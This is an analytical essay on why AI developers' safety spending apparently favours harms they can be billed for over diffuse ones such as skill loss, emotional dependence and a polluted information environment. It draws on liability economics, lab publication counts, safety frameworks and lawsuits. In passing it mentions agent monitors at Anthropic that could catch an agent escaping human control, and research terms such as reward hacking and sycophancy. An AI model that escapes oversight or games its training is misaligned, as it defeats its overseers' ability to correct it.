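# Why AI safety spending favours immediate, billable harms over diffuse ones

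## What makes a harm billable or diffuse?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) pay for safeguards, which are measures to make it less harmful. They hire researchers, test models, filter dangerous requests, monitor how customers use their products and sometimes delay a release. Safeguards take money and time, so developers have to choose which harms to guard against. A common worry in AI governance is that they guard against harms that will cost them money and leave other people to bear the rest.

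If a company copies books without permission to train a language model, the authors can sue. If they win or settle, the company pays a definite sum, and a prudent finance department will have set money aside for it. People who rely on the model for writing, programming or medical diagnosis may also gradually get worse at doing these things unaided. There are early signs of this. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) cites a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI fell by about 6% within months. A clinician could not easily bill anyone for that loss, because it is unclear who should pay or how much.

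A harm is billable if it creates a cost the company can count, such as damages, fines, refunds or lost customers. The copyright claim is one example. Diffuse harm, such as loss of skill, falls on many people in small amounts and is often slow and hard to trace to one company.

### Delay, spread, traceability and price

"Diffuse" covers at least four properties of a harm. They often occur together, but a harm can have one without the others, and each keeps the harm out of a company's accounts in a different way.

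Delay is the time between a company's decision and the harm. A stolen customer database may turn up for sale within weeks, but a decline in a profession's skill could take a decade to show, because people who trained before AI tools arrived still have the old skill. By then the managers who made the decision will probably have left their jobs, and the company may no longer exist.

Spread is the number of people who share the harm. If a million people lose $50 each, the total is $50 million, yet none of them has much reason to hire a lawyer. But a widely shared harm can still be serious for some individuals. OpenAI estimated, in a figure cited by Bengio and colleagues, that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot in a given week. That is about a million people, assuming the roughly 700 million weekly users that Bengio and colleagues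 use for another estimate. The attachment may be trivial for some of them and crowd out much of life for others.

Traceability is how easily someone can connect the harm to one company. In *Uncertainty Over Causation and The Determination of Civil Liability*, the legal economist Steven Shavell (1983) distinguished cases where natural or background factors might have caused the harm from cases where any of several parties might have. Loss of skill involves both kinds of doubt. A programmer's skills may fade through age or a change of job, and the same programmer may have used assistants from three companies. When a user dies after long conversations with a chatbot, the logs usually identify the product, and the dispute is over background causes such as an existing illness. On that question, Bengio and colleagues find only isolated cases in the press, no systematic studies and no clear evidence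 that chatbots cause any particular mental health problem. They also point out that responsibility for an AI product is shared among model developers, application builders, deploying firms and users. Even copyright infringement can be traced only by someone who knows what the company trained on, which companies usually do not disclose.

A harm is easier to bill when a market or a court already puts a price on the loss. Publishers sell licences to books, and courts have long set damages for deaths. Nobody sells the ability to write a clear paragraph without help, or a public debate in which most of the circulating claims are true. These things have value, but someone has to estimate it before a company can enter the loss in its accounts.

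The table applies these properties to six harms. The entries are rough judgements about a typical case.

| Harm | Delay | Spread | Traceable to one company? | Has a price? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright infringement | Short | Many owners, all identifiable | Yes, once the training data are known | Yes |
| Data breach | Short | Often many people | Usually | Partly |
| Death linked to a chatbot | Weeks or months | One person and a family | Product yes, cause disputed | Yes, in court |
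| Emotional dependence | Months or years | A small share of very many users | Partly | Mostly not |
| Loss of skill | Years | Very many people | Hardly | Mostly not |
| Polluted information environment | Years | Everyone | No | No |

The data breach row shows that a harm can be spread across many people and still be largely billable. A breach can affect millions of people, most of whom lose little, but one company held the data, and a regulator or a group lawsuit can combine the small losses into one large claim. A widespread harm is hard to bill mainly when nobody can trace it or put a figure on it.

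Damage to the information environment, the stock of claims, sources and arguments from which people form their beliefs, is at the diffuse end. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways AI could harm both this environment and people's ability to reason: persuasion and manipulation, the habit of handing mental work to machines, and feedback loops in which people and AI systems draw on each other's output until the range of ideas narrows. The paper argues that these probably amplify one another. If so, it may be impossible to calculate any single company's share of the damage, even with full access to its records.

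### Why a catastrophe is a different case

Companies are not billed for loss of skill or for the worst imaginable AI accidents, but only loss of skill is diffuse. Suppose an AI system helps someone release a dangerous pathogen. The harm may lie years ahead, and no market sets a price on avoiding it. But the release would have a date, its victims would suffer severely, and investigators would have strong reasons to find out which system the attacker used.

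The company would still escape most of the cost, for a reason that has little to do with tracing. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, wrote the problem down in a form that keeps the two reasons apart. Let *h* be the size of the harm, *q* the probability that the victims sue, and *y* the value of everything the company owns. Once an accident has happened, the company can expect to pay

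*q* × min(*h*, *y*),

that is, the probability of a lawsuit multiplied by the harm or by the company's assets, whichever is smaller. Take the million people who each lose $50. If there is one chance in a hundred that they sue, the company expects to pay $500,000 for a harm of $50 million, or 1%. Now take a catastrophe that does $1 trillion of damage, caused by a company with assets of $100 billion. Even if a lawsuit is certain, the company can pay no more than 10%, and then it is bankrupt. (The figures are invented.) Lawyers call a company in this position judgment-proof: it cannot pay the damages that a court could order, so the threat of them deters it only weakly.

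Shavell connected a low *q* with harm that is hard to trace or highly dispersed, especially in health and environmental cases, and noted that even a large firm can do damage beyond its means. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) again listed the inability to pay and the chance of escaping a lawsuit as separate considerations in choosing between lawsuits and regulation. A developer that spends heavily to prevent a pandemic is guarding against harm larger than its assets, so we cannot infer from its budget that it will also spend on harm that nobody can trace.

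### Externalities, public goods and liability

Economists call a cost or benefit an externality when it falls on people outside a transaction and is missing from its price. The textbook chapter *Externalities and the Environment* gives the example of a firm that could spend money to pollute less. Society would benefit greatly, but the firm has no private incentive to spend the money.

*Externalities* (2012), a chapter of *The Theory of Environmental Policy* by the economists William Baumol and Wallace Oates, begins by describing the concept as in some ways "extraordinarily elusive". Two of the distinctions it discusses are useful for AI. The first is whether a loss reaches people only through prices. A translator who loses customers to a cheaper AI service suffers a real loss, but the customers gain from the lower price, and economists generally do not count this as a market failure. The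 second is whether one victim's share of a harm leaves less for the next. Rubbish dumped in one garden is not in the neighbour's garden, whereas smog is as bad for the millionth person who breathes it as for the first. *Depletable externalities and Pigouvian taxation*, a paper that disputes Baumol and Oates's conclusion about compensating victims, calls harms like rubbish depletable and harms like smog undepletable. A polluted information environment resembles the undepletable kind.

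Protection against smog is a public good, because one person's use of it does not diminish it and nobody can exclude those who did not pay. Some AI safeguards are also public goods. If one developer published a reliable way to detect fabricated news, its competitors and their customers would benefit too. Bengio and colleagues argue that the benefits of society's general resilience to AI are so widely shared that each organisation has reason to invest too little in it.

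Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, is the main way to turn an externality back into a cost for the company. Accident law governs liability for accidents, and Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* defines it as the rules governing whether victims can sue and collect payment from those who injured them. Copyright and data protection have their own rules, which also impose costs on the company.

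Loss of skill does not fit the definition of an externality very well, because it falls mostly on the company's own customers. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) treats such cases separately as "internalities", meaning harm that people do to themselves because an AI system manipulates them or exploits their biases. The examples it takes from earlier research include weaker formation of cognitive skills. In the basic version of its model, people foresee the harm to themselves and buy an AI product only if its usefulness minus that harm is at least its price. Suppose a subscription provides someone with $100 of value a year, but they expect it to do $20 of damage to their skills. They will pay at most $80, so the company loses up to $20 in revenue and the harm is billable even without a court. If the customer doesn't notice the damage, the company can charge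 the full $100. Whether loss of skill is billable therefore depends partly on whether users notice it, which is difficult when it happens over years.

### The claim and its foundations

The claim under test comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI that more than 100 experts helped to produce. In a passage on market failures, Bengio and colleagues write that private companies have fewer incentives to invest in safety when harms are "diffuse, delayed, or difficult to trace back to their source". They add that many harms fall on third parties, so companies may lack sufficient reason to reduce them. The quoted terms correspond to spread, delay and traceability. The passage does not list price, but it ends by saying that the cost of developing a product leaves out part of its cost to society.

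Their example, AI-generated intimate images of people who never consented, is an odd one. The psychological and social costs to victims are clearly an externality, but each victim is identifiable, and the injury is severe and more or less immediate. The developer is protected because a user made the image, possibly with a model that nobody can identify afterwards. The example supports the part of the claim about tracing but gives little support to the parts about delay and spread.

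Bengio and colleagues cite three works for the central sentence, none of them about AI. Baumol and Oates's book supplies the general theory of externalities, with pollution as its main case. The second work is a 2022 review of the economics of tobacco regulation by Philip DeCicca, Donald Kenkel and Michael Lovenheim. Because its harm takes decades to appear and falls largely on its users, tobacco is a closer analogy to loss of skill than smog is. The third, *Short-Termism, the Financial Crisis, and Corporate Governance* (Dallas, 2011), examines, in light of the 2007–2009 crisis, why managers and investors concentrate on quarterly results at the expense of a firm's long-term value. Its argument reaches further than the theory of externalities, because a short-sighted company may neglect even a cost it will eventually bear in full. Delay could therefore weaken the incentive to invest in safety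 even where the harm is perfectly traceable.

Bengio and colleagues support their sentence about third parties with a paper on evidence-based AI policy and an earlier version of the study by Guerreiro and colleagues, which does deal with AI. That study is a mathematical model with two periods, in which a single developer decides whether to release a product at once or try it on a limited group first. The developer's choices differ from the best ones for society because it does not fully bear the harm to others. The model also assumes that developers are more optimistic about risks than everyone else, which widens the gap. The study carefully works out what follows if companies do not bear the harm they cause others, but it contains no data on what they spend, and its basic version does not compare traceable harms with untraceable ones. Shavell, whom Bengio and colleagues do not cite in the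 passage, offers better support on tracing. In his model, a company takes less care than it should whenever a lawsuit is less than certain.

The claim is therefore a prediction based on general theory and the record of other industries. The theory is respectable and the prediction is plausible, but none of these works measured whether AI companies behave this way.

### What would count against it

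The simplest evidence against a preference for billable harms would be that developers spend about as much on diffuse ones, in proportion to the damage each does. Spending has to be compared with damage because a small budget for a small harm doesn't show neglect. Oates and Baumol, writing about pollution, accepted that it can be right to leave minor damage alone when fixing it would cost more. Low spending might also mean that nobody yet knows how to reduce the harm, in which case a larger bill would not quickly produce a better safeguard.

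Changes over time would test the theory more sharply. Bills matter less than it implies if courts or legislators make a previously unbilled harm expensive and companies do not respond, or if companies spend heavily on a slow, untraceable harm before anyone threatens them with a cost.

Voluntary restraint by a firm is only weak evidence that it guards against diffuse harms. Guerreiro and colleagues recall that when they first presented their model, people often thought it implausible that a firm would deliberately limit a release to learn about risks to society. In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic did roughly that with Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model. This suggests that companies sometimes guard against a harm before anyone has billed them for it. But the main concern was the model's ability to hack, and a cyberattack has a date and an identifiable victim.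 A comparable sacrifice to protect users' skills or the quality of public information would be much stronger evidence.

A single safeguard can also reduce both billable and diffuse harms. A company that fears a lawsuit over a suicide might train its chatbot to discourage very long, intense conversations, which could also reduce dependence among thousands of users who would never sue. If many safeguards work this way, a developer could prevent a good deal of diffuse harm without budgeting for it.

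## Which harms does AI safety work cover today?

Testing the claim directly would require comparing a developer's safety spending on each type of harm with an estimate of the damage that type does. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. The available evidence is indirect: how labs divide their computing power, what they publish, which risks they name in their policies and which accidents outsiders record.

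This evidence only partly fits the claim. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish little on several diffuse harms. But they also publish little on copyright, even though authors and publishers are suing them over it, and they publish a lot on catastrophes for which they have never had to pay.

### What labs spend

Frontier labs do not routinely disclose what they spend on safety. Anthropic first made its finances public on October 26, 2026, when it filed a prospectus for a share sale, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). US accounting rules require companies to disclose their total research and development costs but have no separate line for safety, and the figures that commentators took from the prospectus are totals. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion.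 The loss has little to do with the company's spending. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributed it to notes that Anthropic had to revalue as its stock rose. R&D World reported that Anthropic spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026. Some of that money pays for safety work, but how much cannot be determined from the total.

A prospectus is also a sales document, and Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If so, it would be a mistake to infer a low safety budget from what the company tells investors.

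Anthropic's stated aims extend to diffuse harms. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) lists five goals, one of which is for AI to strengthen democracy and global stability. These commitments would allow the company to spend heavily on protecting the information environment, for example, but they do not specify how much it should spend.

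The closest thing to a safety budget is the share of computing power used for safety work. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic proposed that the public be able to follow how much AI research AI performs itself, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates its computing power. Safety work took about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development between July 13 and 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. AI-driven research took about 12%.

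Josh You reported for Epoch AI, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If all of it had gone to research and development, and if that week in July was typical, safety's 6% share would come to just under $600 million. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*, put the quarter's revenue at $17 billion, so safety's share would be about 3.5% of revenue. The true figure must be lower, because part of the computing power serves paying customers.

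Computing power is a poor measure of total effort, though. Anthropic itself cautioned that safety research usually needs much less of it than training a frontier model does, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release. The problem is worse for diffuse harms. A team that interviewed users for a year about their dependence on a chatbot would use very little computing power, whereas a team that ran automated tests on millions of simulated conversations would use far more. So even a breakdown of the 6% by type of harm would probably understate work on loss of skill or dependence.

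The figures on oversight are more detailed. In August 2026 Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by AI agents and found that its real-time monitors had blocked about one in 47,000 actions. A second system reviews work that agents have already finished, flagging about 100,000 transcripts a week and passing the 50 or so most urgent to a human reviewer. An agent that deletes files or leaks secrets on Anthropic's own systems does harm that is immediate, traceable and largely at Anthropic's expense, so this safeguard fits the claim. It might also catch an agent that was escaping human control, one of the catastrophes that labs worry about. None of the three measurements concerns users' skills, their attachment to chatbots or the quality of public information.

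### What labs publish

Publications are easier to count than money. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The researchers used OpenAI's o3-mini model to help pick out 1,178 papers about safety and reliability and sort them into eight categories. To avoid counting joint work twice, they credited each institution with its share of a paper's authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half a paper for OpenAI. By this count, the companies produced 1,527 papers on generative AI of all kinds and the universities 3,578.

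Strauss and colleagues then searched titles and abstracts for words related to risky uses and effects of AI products. They found 67 company papers and 217 university papers. Their best-known result comes from these counts. Only 4% of company papers, compared with 6% of university papers, deal with high-stakes areas such as persuasion and misinformation.

The 4% is a share of all papers on generative AI, including those on how to make models more capable, not just safety papers. It also combines diffuse harms with some of the most billable ones, since the search terms covered copyright, coding errors and false statements by chatbots as well as persuasion and misinformation. The low total is therefore no evidence that companies prefer billable harms. To find out whether they do, we have to look at the subjects separately.

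The table gives the counts. The last column shows how many papers the companies would have published on each subject if they had kept to their overall ratio of about 0.43 papers per university paper.

| Subject | University papers | Company papers | Company papers expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 23 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 23 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 15 |
| Accuracy | 28 | 24 | 12 |
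| Effects on behaviour | 16 | 6 | 7 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 7 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 6 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1 |

(The rows add up to slightly more than 67 and 217, presumably because some papers match two subjects.)

Two rows largely fit the claim. Companies published twice as many papers on accuracy as expected from their overall output. Customers notice when a chatbot invents a legal case or writes faulty code, and they can cancel their subscriptions or sue. Companies published about a third of the expected number of papers on misinformation, which mostly harms people who are not customers. Misinformation and effects on behaviour together account for at most 14 company papers, less than 1% of the total.

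The other rows support the claim less strongly. Copyright infringement is about as billable as a harm can be. Strauss and colleagues counted nearly 30 copyright lawsuits against model developers, yet the companies published only two papers on the subject. A company facing such a lawsuit can hire lawyers, buy licences or filter what its model reproduces, all without publishing a paper. It may also have good reason not to publish. Strauss and colleagues argue that detailed records of a product's behaviour can reveal liabilities no firm wants to advertise. Publication counts may therefore understate what companies spend on the harms that cost them most.

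The companies published about as much on behavioural effects as expected, but the search terms for this subject were mixed. They included persuasion and addictiveness as well as sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter or agree with its users, and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its training is scored. None of the papers, from companies or universities, dealt with addiction to chatbots or the relationships people form with them. The misinformation terms likewise included phishing, a kind of fraud with identifiable victims. The numbers are so small that misclassifying a handful of papers would change the results.

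University research helps test the billing explanation. Universities don't get sued over ChatGPT, so if bills were all that mattered, academics should have been free to study the diffuse harms that companies ignored. They published far more than companies did on misinformation, but they too published nothing on addiction. One likely reason is that companies hold the records of what users ask and how long they stay, while outside researchers depend on limited samples. Another is that the subject was new in early 2025, when the count ended.

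Overall, 16% of company papers were about safety and reliability, compared with 12% of university papers. Measured by citations, companies were most influential in testing and in alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend). Research on ethics and bias was far more prominent in universities. Most of the testing was done before release. When Strauss and colleagues had two AI models sort the testing papers, only about 15–35% dealt substantively with products already in use, with similar shares for companies and universities.

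Some of this alignment research pays for itself by improving products. But much of it concerns models that might escape human control, and no court has yet ordered a lab to pay damages for such an escape. Strauss and colleagues see interest in these improbable disasters as one cause of the neglect of everyday harms, alongside commercial incentives. If they are right, the money a harm could cost a lab only partly explains what safety research covers.

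The study also misses safeguards that labs pay for but do not write papers about. Only four papers in its database dealt with moderation and filtering, although companies use both widely. Strauss and colleagues note that Google DeepMind may be holding back research for competitive reasons.

A smaller and more recent count, *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, all published by the end of 2025. An AI model judged from each title whether the item was about safety. The share of safety items was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and falling at Anthropic, which has the strongest reputation for safety of the three.

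The trend at Anthropic may be an artefact of the count, which left out the separate alignment site where the company publishes many of its safety findings. Google DeepMind's index includes a lot of scientific work unrelated to chatbots, which lowers its safety share. All three labs keep much of their research on improving frontier models secret, which raises theirs. The count also gave a short blog post the same weight as a year-long study. The main drawback for the present question is that the count separated safety research from everything else but did not distinguish between kinds of harm, so a lab could have moved its entire safety effort from bioweapons to emotional dependence without changing the result.

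The source of that count recommends the AI Safety Index as a much better guide. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, produces the index by asking independent experts to grade companies in several areas, including current harms and preparation for existential risk. In the summer 2025 edition, no company scored above a D for existential safety. The labs had published many papers on catastrophe, but these evidently did not persuade the graders that the labs were ready for one. However, the grades measure how well a company is doing, so a company with a large budget can still get a poor grade.

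### Which risks safety policies name

Most frontier labs have published a frontier safety framework, a policy that lists the severe risks the lab tests for and what the lab will do if a model reaches certain thresholds. These frameworks are relevant to spending because they can lead a lab to delay or restrict a release, which is among the most expensive safeguards a developer has.

Bengio and colleagues compare AI labs' frameworks and repeatedly find the same three risks: help with chemical, biological or other weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development by automating AI research. Only a few labs go further. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, and Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells mainly to businesses, includes discriminatory outputs. The frameworks don't usually cover loss of skill or emotional dependence.

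OpenAI went in the opposite direction from Google DeepMind. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and models that act autonomously. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the list. It said it would handle it through other measures, such as its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of influence operations.

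Under the revised framework, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm would be either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

These criteria are sensible for deciding when to stop a release, but they make it hard for a diffuse harm to qualify. Gradual loss of skill would probably fail the last test, even if the total harm were enormous, because it is not instantaneous and a person can often relearn a skill. Damage to the information environment might well be irremediable, but it would be hard to measure, as the criteria require, and because propaganda is much older than AI, someone would have to show how much of the damage was new. This result does not require a bias towards billable harms. A lab that cared only about the public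 good might draw up a similar list if it wanted clear thresholds that its staff could test before a launch.

Even Google DeepMind's entry on manipulation focuses on models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing harm on a severe scale. A chatbot that made a hundred million people slightly more credulous without anyone intending it would fit that description poorly. Strauss and colleagues noticed the same slant in the labs' public disclosures, which mostly cover malicious users and contain little about harm from ordinary commercial use.

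Anthropic revised its framework in February 2026. A blog essay, *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, describes how version 3.0 removed the company's commitment to pause development under certain conditions. Anthropic replaced the commitment with regular risk reports, outside review in some cases, and a roadmap of goals that it calls ambitious but nonbinding. It also changed some safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. These changes loosen Anthropic's obligations on catastrophic risks, and none extends the framework to diffuse harms.

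The frameworks are the clearest evidence against the simple form of the claim, because they mainly cover catastrophes, and the lab would never pay for most of the damage from one. But catastrophes are not diffuse, so the frameworks are consistent with a company neglecting harms that are slow and hard to trace while working hard on harms it would not be billed for.

### What incident records miss

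Outsiders often use incident databases to learn what harm AI is doing. The best known, the AI Incident Database, is a public catalogue built largely from news reports. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that also draws on the news. These databases track harm, not spending, but they influence which harms regulators, journalists and researchers ask companies about.

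A harm normally has to become a news story before it enters an incident database. A teenager's death after long conversations with a chatbot qualifies, as does a lawyer citing cases that a model invented. The fall in clinicians' ability to detect tumours was found only through a study, because no single missed tumour would have revealed it. Such a database could therefore grow for years without showing that a profession was losing its skills.

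The same bias can affect research priorities. Strauss and colleagues call the existing databases piecemeal and suggest that lawsuits are a useful guide to which safety research should come first. Court cases bring out documents and testimony that can help researchers find neglected harms, but people sue over harms that are severe and traceable. Researchers who used lawsuits to set their priorities would study self-harm and copyright before loss of skill, and would repeat the preference for billable harms that the claim attributes to companies.

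Incident records cannot be the main influence on the labs themselves, because the catastrophes that dominate the labs' frameworks hardly appear in those records. Labs study these risks through deliberate tests, such as checking whether a model can help a novice with a dangerous experiment. Slow harms could be studied deliberately too, but a laboratory test before release is unsuited to harms that take months of use to develop, so researchers would have to follow the same people over time.

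The companies already hold much of the necessary data. Anthropic built a tool called Clio to study patterns in conversations without exposing individual users. Strauss and colleagues point out that it covered users of the company's own app but not people who reached its models through other businesses' products. They propose giving accredited researchers protected access to companies' logs. The researchers could then measure, among other things, whether assistants designed to hold people's attention push them towards addictive use.

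## Why does a company spend more on harms it has to pay for?

A company that wants to keep its own costs down will add safeguards as long as each extra dollar spent on them saves it more than a dollar in expected bills. The smaller the share of a harm it expects to pay for, the sooner it will stop adding safeguards, even when the harm is enormous.

### A model of the decision

Suppose an AI product would do *h* million dollars of harm without safeguards, and spending *x* million on them reduces the harm to *h*/(1 + *x*). The first million halves the harm, and each further million achieves less than the one before. The company expects to pay only a fraction *s* of the harm that remains, known as its internalised share. Its total cost is

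*x* + *s* × *h*/(1 + *x*).

At the margin, each extra million adds 1 to the first term and takes *s* × *h*/(1 + *x*)² off the second. The total is lowest when these are equal, which happens when (1 + *x*)² = *s* × *h*. So the company spends

*x* = √(*s* × *h*) − 1,

or nothing at all if *s* × *h* is less than 1. Society as a whole bears all of the harm, so the best amount for society comes from the same formula with *s* = 1.

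To get *s*, we multiply the chance that someone traces the harm to the company and makes it answer, the share of the loss they can then recover, and a discount for delay. Take two harms that would each do $100 million of damage. The first is prompt and easy to trace, so *s* = 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81. The second is diffuse, so *s* = 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.04. A discount of 0.5 is what a company would apply to a bill about seven years away if it demanded a 10% yearly return on its investments, whatever rate would be right for society. (All these figures are invented.)

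| | Best for society | Traced, prompt harm | Diffuse harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share the company pays (*s*) | 1 | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| Spending on safeguards | $9m | $8m | $1m |
| Harm that remains | $10m | $11.1m | $50m |
| Spending plus remaining harm | $19m | $19.1m | $51m |

The company escapes about a fifth of the bill for the traced harm, but this costs society only about $0.1 million, because the ninth million dollars of spending would have achieved little. Neglecting the diffuse harm costs society $32 million. A manager who spent the full $9 million on it would spare the public another $40 million of harm but raise the company's own expected cost from $3 million to $9.4 million. Even if investigators could trace every case of the diffuse harm, *s* would rise only to 0.2 and spending to about $3.5 million, still well short of $9 million.

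*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) applies a more general version of this formula to safety training. Tsoy notes that Gordon and Loeb used the same form in 2002 for spending on computer security. In the general version, an exponent β measures how readily extra safety data reduces accidents, and the example above sets it to 1. With β = ½, the best spending for society would be $12.6 million, while the company would spend $10.8 million on the traced harm and $0.6 million on the diffuse one, so the gap does not depend on the square root.

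This depends on the company knowing *h* and *s* and having a safeguard that works. Nobody has shown that a million dollars would halve skill loss among AI users. If a safeguard against a diffuse harm works poorly, the best level of spending for society may also be low.

### How the law sets the company's share

In the United States, someone who sues over an injury usually has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused it. The programmer who lost skill after using assistants from three companies can't show this if each company is equally likely to be responsible, because each has only a one-in-three chance of being the cause. None of them has to pay. The rule can also make a company pay too much. If its product caused 60% of a group of indistinguishable injuries, every victim could show that it was probably to blame, and it could have to pay for all of them.

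Plaintiffs in federal court also need standing, which means a concrete injury of their own. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The Supreme Court let only the 1,853 people whose reports the agency had sent to other businesses recover damages for the false flags. Someone who has merely read a lot of AI-generated falsehoods would have even more trouble showing a concrete injury.

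Even a plaintiff who can prove causation may recover only part of the loss. Courts generally reject negligence claims for purely financial loss from people who had no contract with the defendant, partly because they fear that such liability would have no limit. This rule would apply to a local newspaper that lost readers to fabricated stories. Courts are similarly reluctant to compensate purely emotional harm. In *Metro-North v. Buckley* (1997), the Supreme Court rejected a distress claim from a railway worker who had breathed asbestos dust for about an hour a day over three years and feared cancer, but had no symptoms. Many people who depend emotionally on a chatbot would be in a similar position because they are distressed but have no diagnosis.

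Delay lowers *s* through legal deadlines as well as through discounting. States typically give injured people only a few years to sue, although that period often starts when they could first have discovered the injury.

Finally, the company may be judgment-proof, meaning that it can't pay for all the harm it causes. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell showed that such a company also has too little reason to buy liability insurance, because it would be paying partly to cover losses that its victims would otherwise bear. Suppose a catastrophe costing $1 trillion has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, so the expected harm is again $100 million. Mowshowitz calculated from Anthropic's prospectus that the company had about $131 billion on hand. If that were all it could lose, it would pay at most 13% of the damage, and by the formula it would spend $2.6 million on prevention when $9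 million would be best for society.

The owners could also lose much of what the company is worth, not just its cash. Investors valued it at $965 billion in its latest funding round, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). A catastrophe could destroy most of that value as customers left and governments intervened, even if the victims received little compensation. With this loss included, the owners would lose nearly as much as society in a $1 trillion catastrophe, but only about a twentieth as much in one that cost $20 trillion.

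Court records show the effect of these rules. In *Visible to the Court*, Yu and Hutson (2026) sorted the AI disputes in 559 US federal court opinions into seven topics. Intellectual property was the largest, at about 29%, while the closest category in the AI Incident Database makes up only 0.2% of its incidents. Under a tenth of the opinions dealt with negligent or intentional conduct that caused distress or other identifiable harm, and they found no significant number about AI displacing workers. They conclude that outcomes depend less on where AI has done harm than on which harms existing law recognises.

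The comparison somewhat exaggerates the mismatch. Intellectual property cases include patent disputes between companies, which nobody would report as AI incidents, and the study leaves out state courts, where people bring many injury claims. But *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026), a trade-press report on a different set of records, points to the same conclusion. It covers a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which businesses that merely use AI hardly appear yet.

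The number of lawsuits has also grown much more slowly than the use of AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that suits involving frontier AI have roughly tripled since 2023, while businesses' spending on access to the models has grown 25-fold. Suits per dollar of spending have fallen by almost 90%. Safer models could explain some of the fall, as could the years it takes for an injury to become a lawsuit. The number of suits also doesn't measure their size, and a single settlement can be larger than hundreds of small claims combined.

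### Books, chatbots and scam adverts

The largest bill so far came from a copyright lawsuit over books. Authors and publishers sued Anthropic for downloading their works from two pirate collections, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. The settlement provides a $1.5 billion fund, or about $3,000 per work before fees, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of $1.5 Billion Proposed Class Action Settlement*. The law firm Ropes & Gray's summary, *Anthropic's Landmark Copyright Settlement* (2025), described it as the largest publicly reported copyright recovery in history if approved. The court gave final approval in July 2026.

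Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement* quotes the law professor Deven Desai as saying that books cost about $20 on average and that the company should simply have bought them. At that price, the roughly 500,000 works would have cost $10 million. If the lost sale is the right measure of the harm, Anthropic's $1.5 billion payment was 150 times the harm, so *s* can be far above 1. Authors might reply that a model trained on their books harms them more than one lost sale does. The bill was so high because US copyright law already let owners claim a fixed sum per work, up to $150,000 for wilful infringement, without proving what they lost. The harm was spread over many owners, but a class action combined their claims.

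Companies responded to this kind of bill much as the model predicts. According to Judge William Alsup's June 2025 ruling in the case, Anthropic became less keen on pirated books for legal reasons and spent many millions of dollars buying and scanning printed ones. It did so before the authors sued, so the expected bill was enough to change its behaviour. Bloomberg Government reports that competitors such as OpenAI signed licensing deals with publishers partly to avoid litigation. Anthropic's earlier downloads fit the model less well. Either it badly underestimated the bill or it thought getting the books quickly was worth the risk.

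Lawsuits over deaths linked to chatbots are a harder test, because the main loss is not financial and the cause is in dispute. In October 2024 the mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who died by suicide, sued Character.AI, which runs chatbots that play characters. The same day, the company announced new safeguards, including a pop-up that directs users to a suicide helpline and a reminder after an hour of use. A year later it barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued it over their son's death.

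In October 2025, OpenAI published its estimate of users' emotional attachment and said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. If the lawsuit prompted this work, a claim over one death led the company to spend money on a diffuse harm for which it could expect almost no bills.

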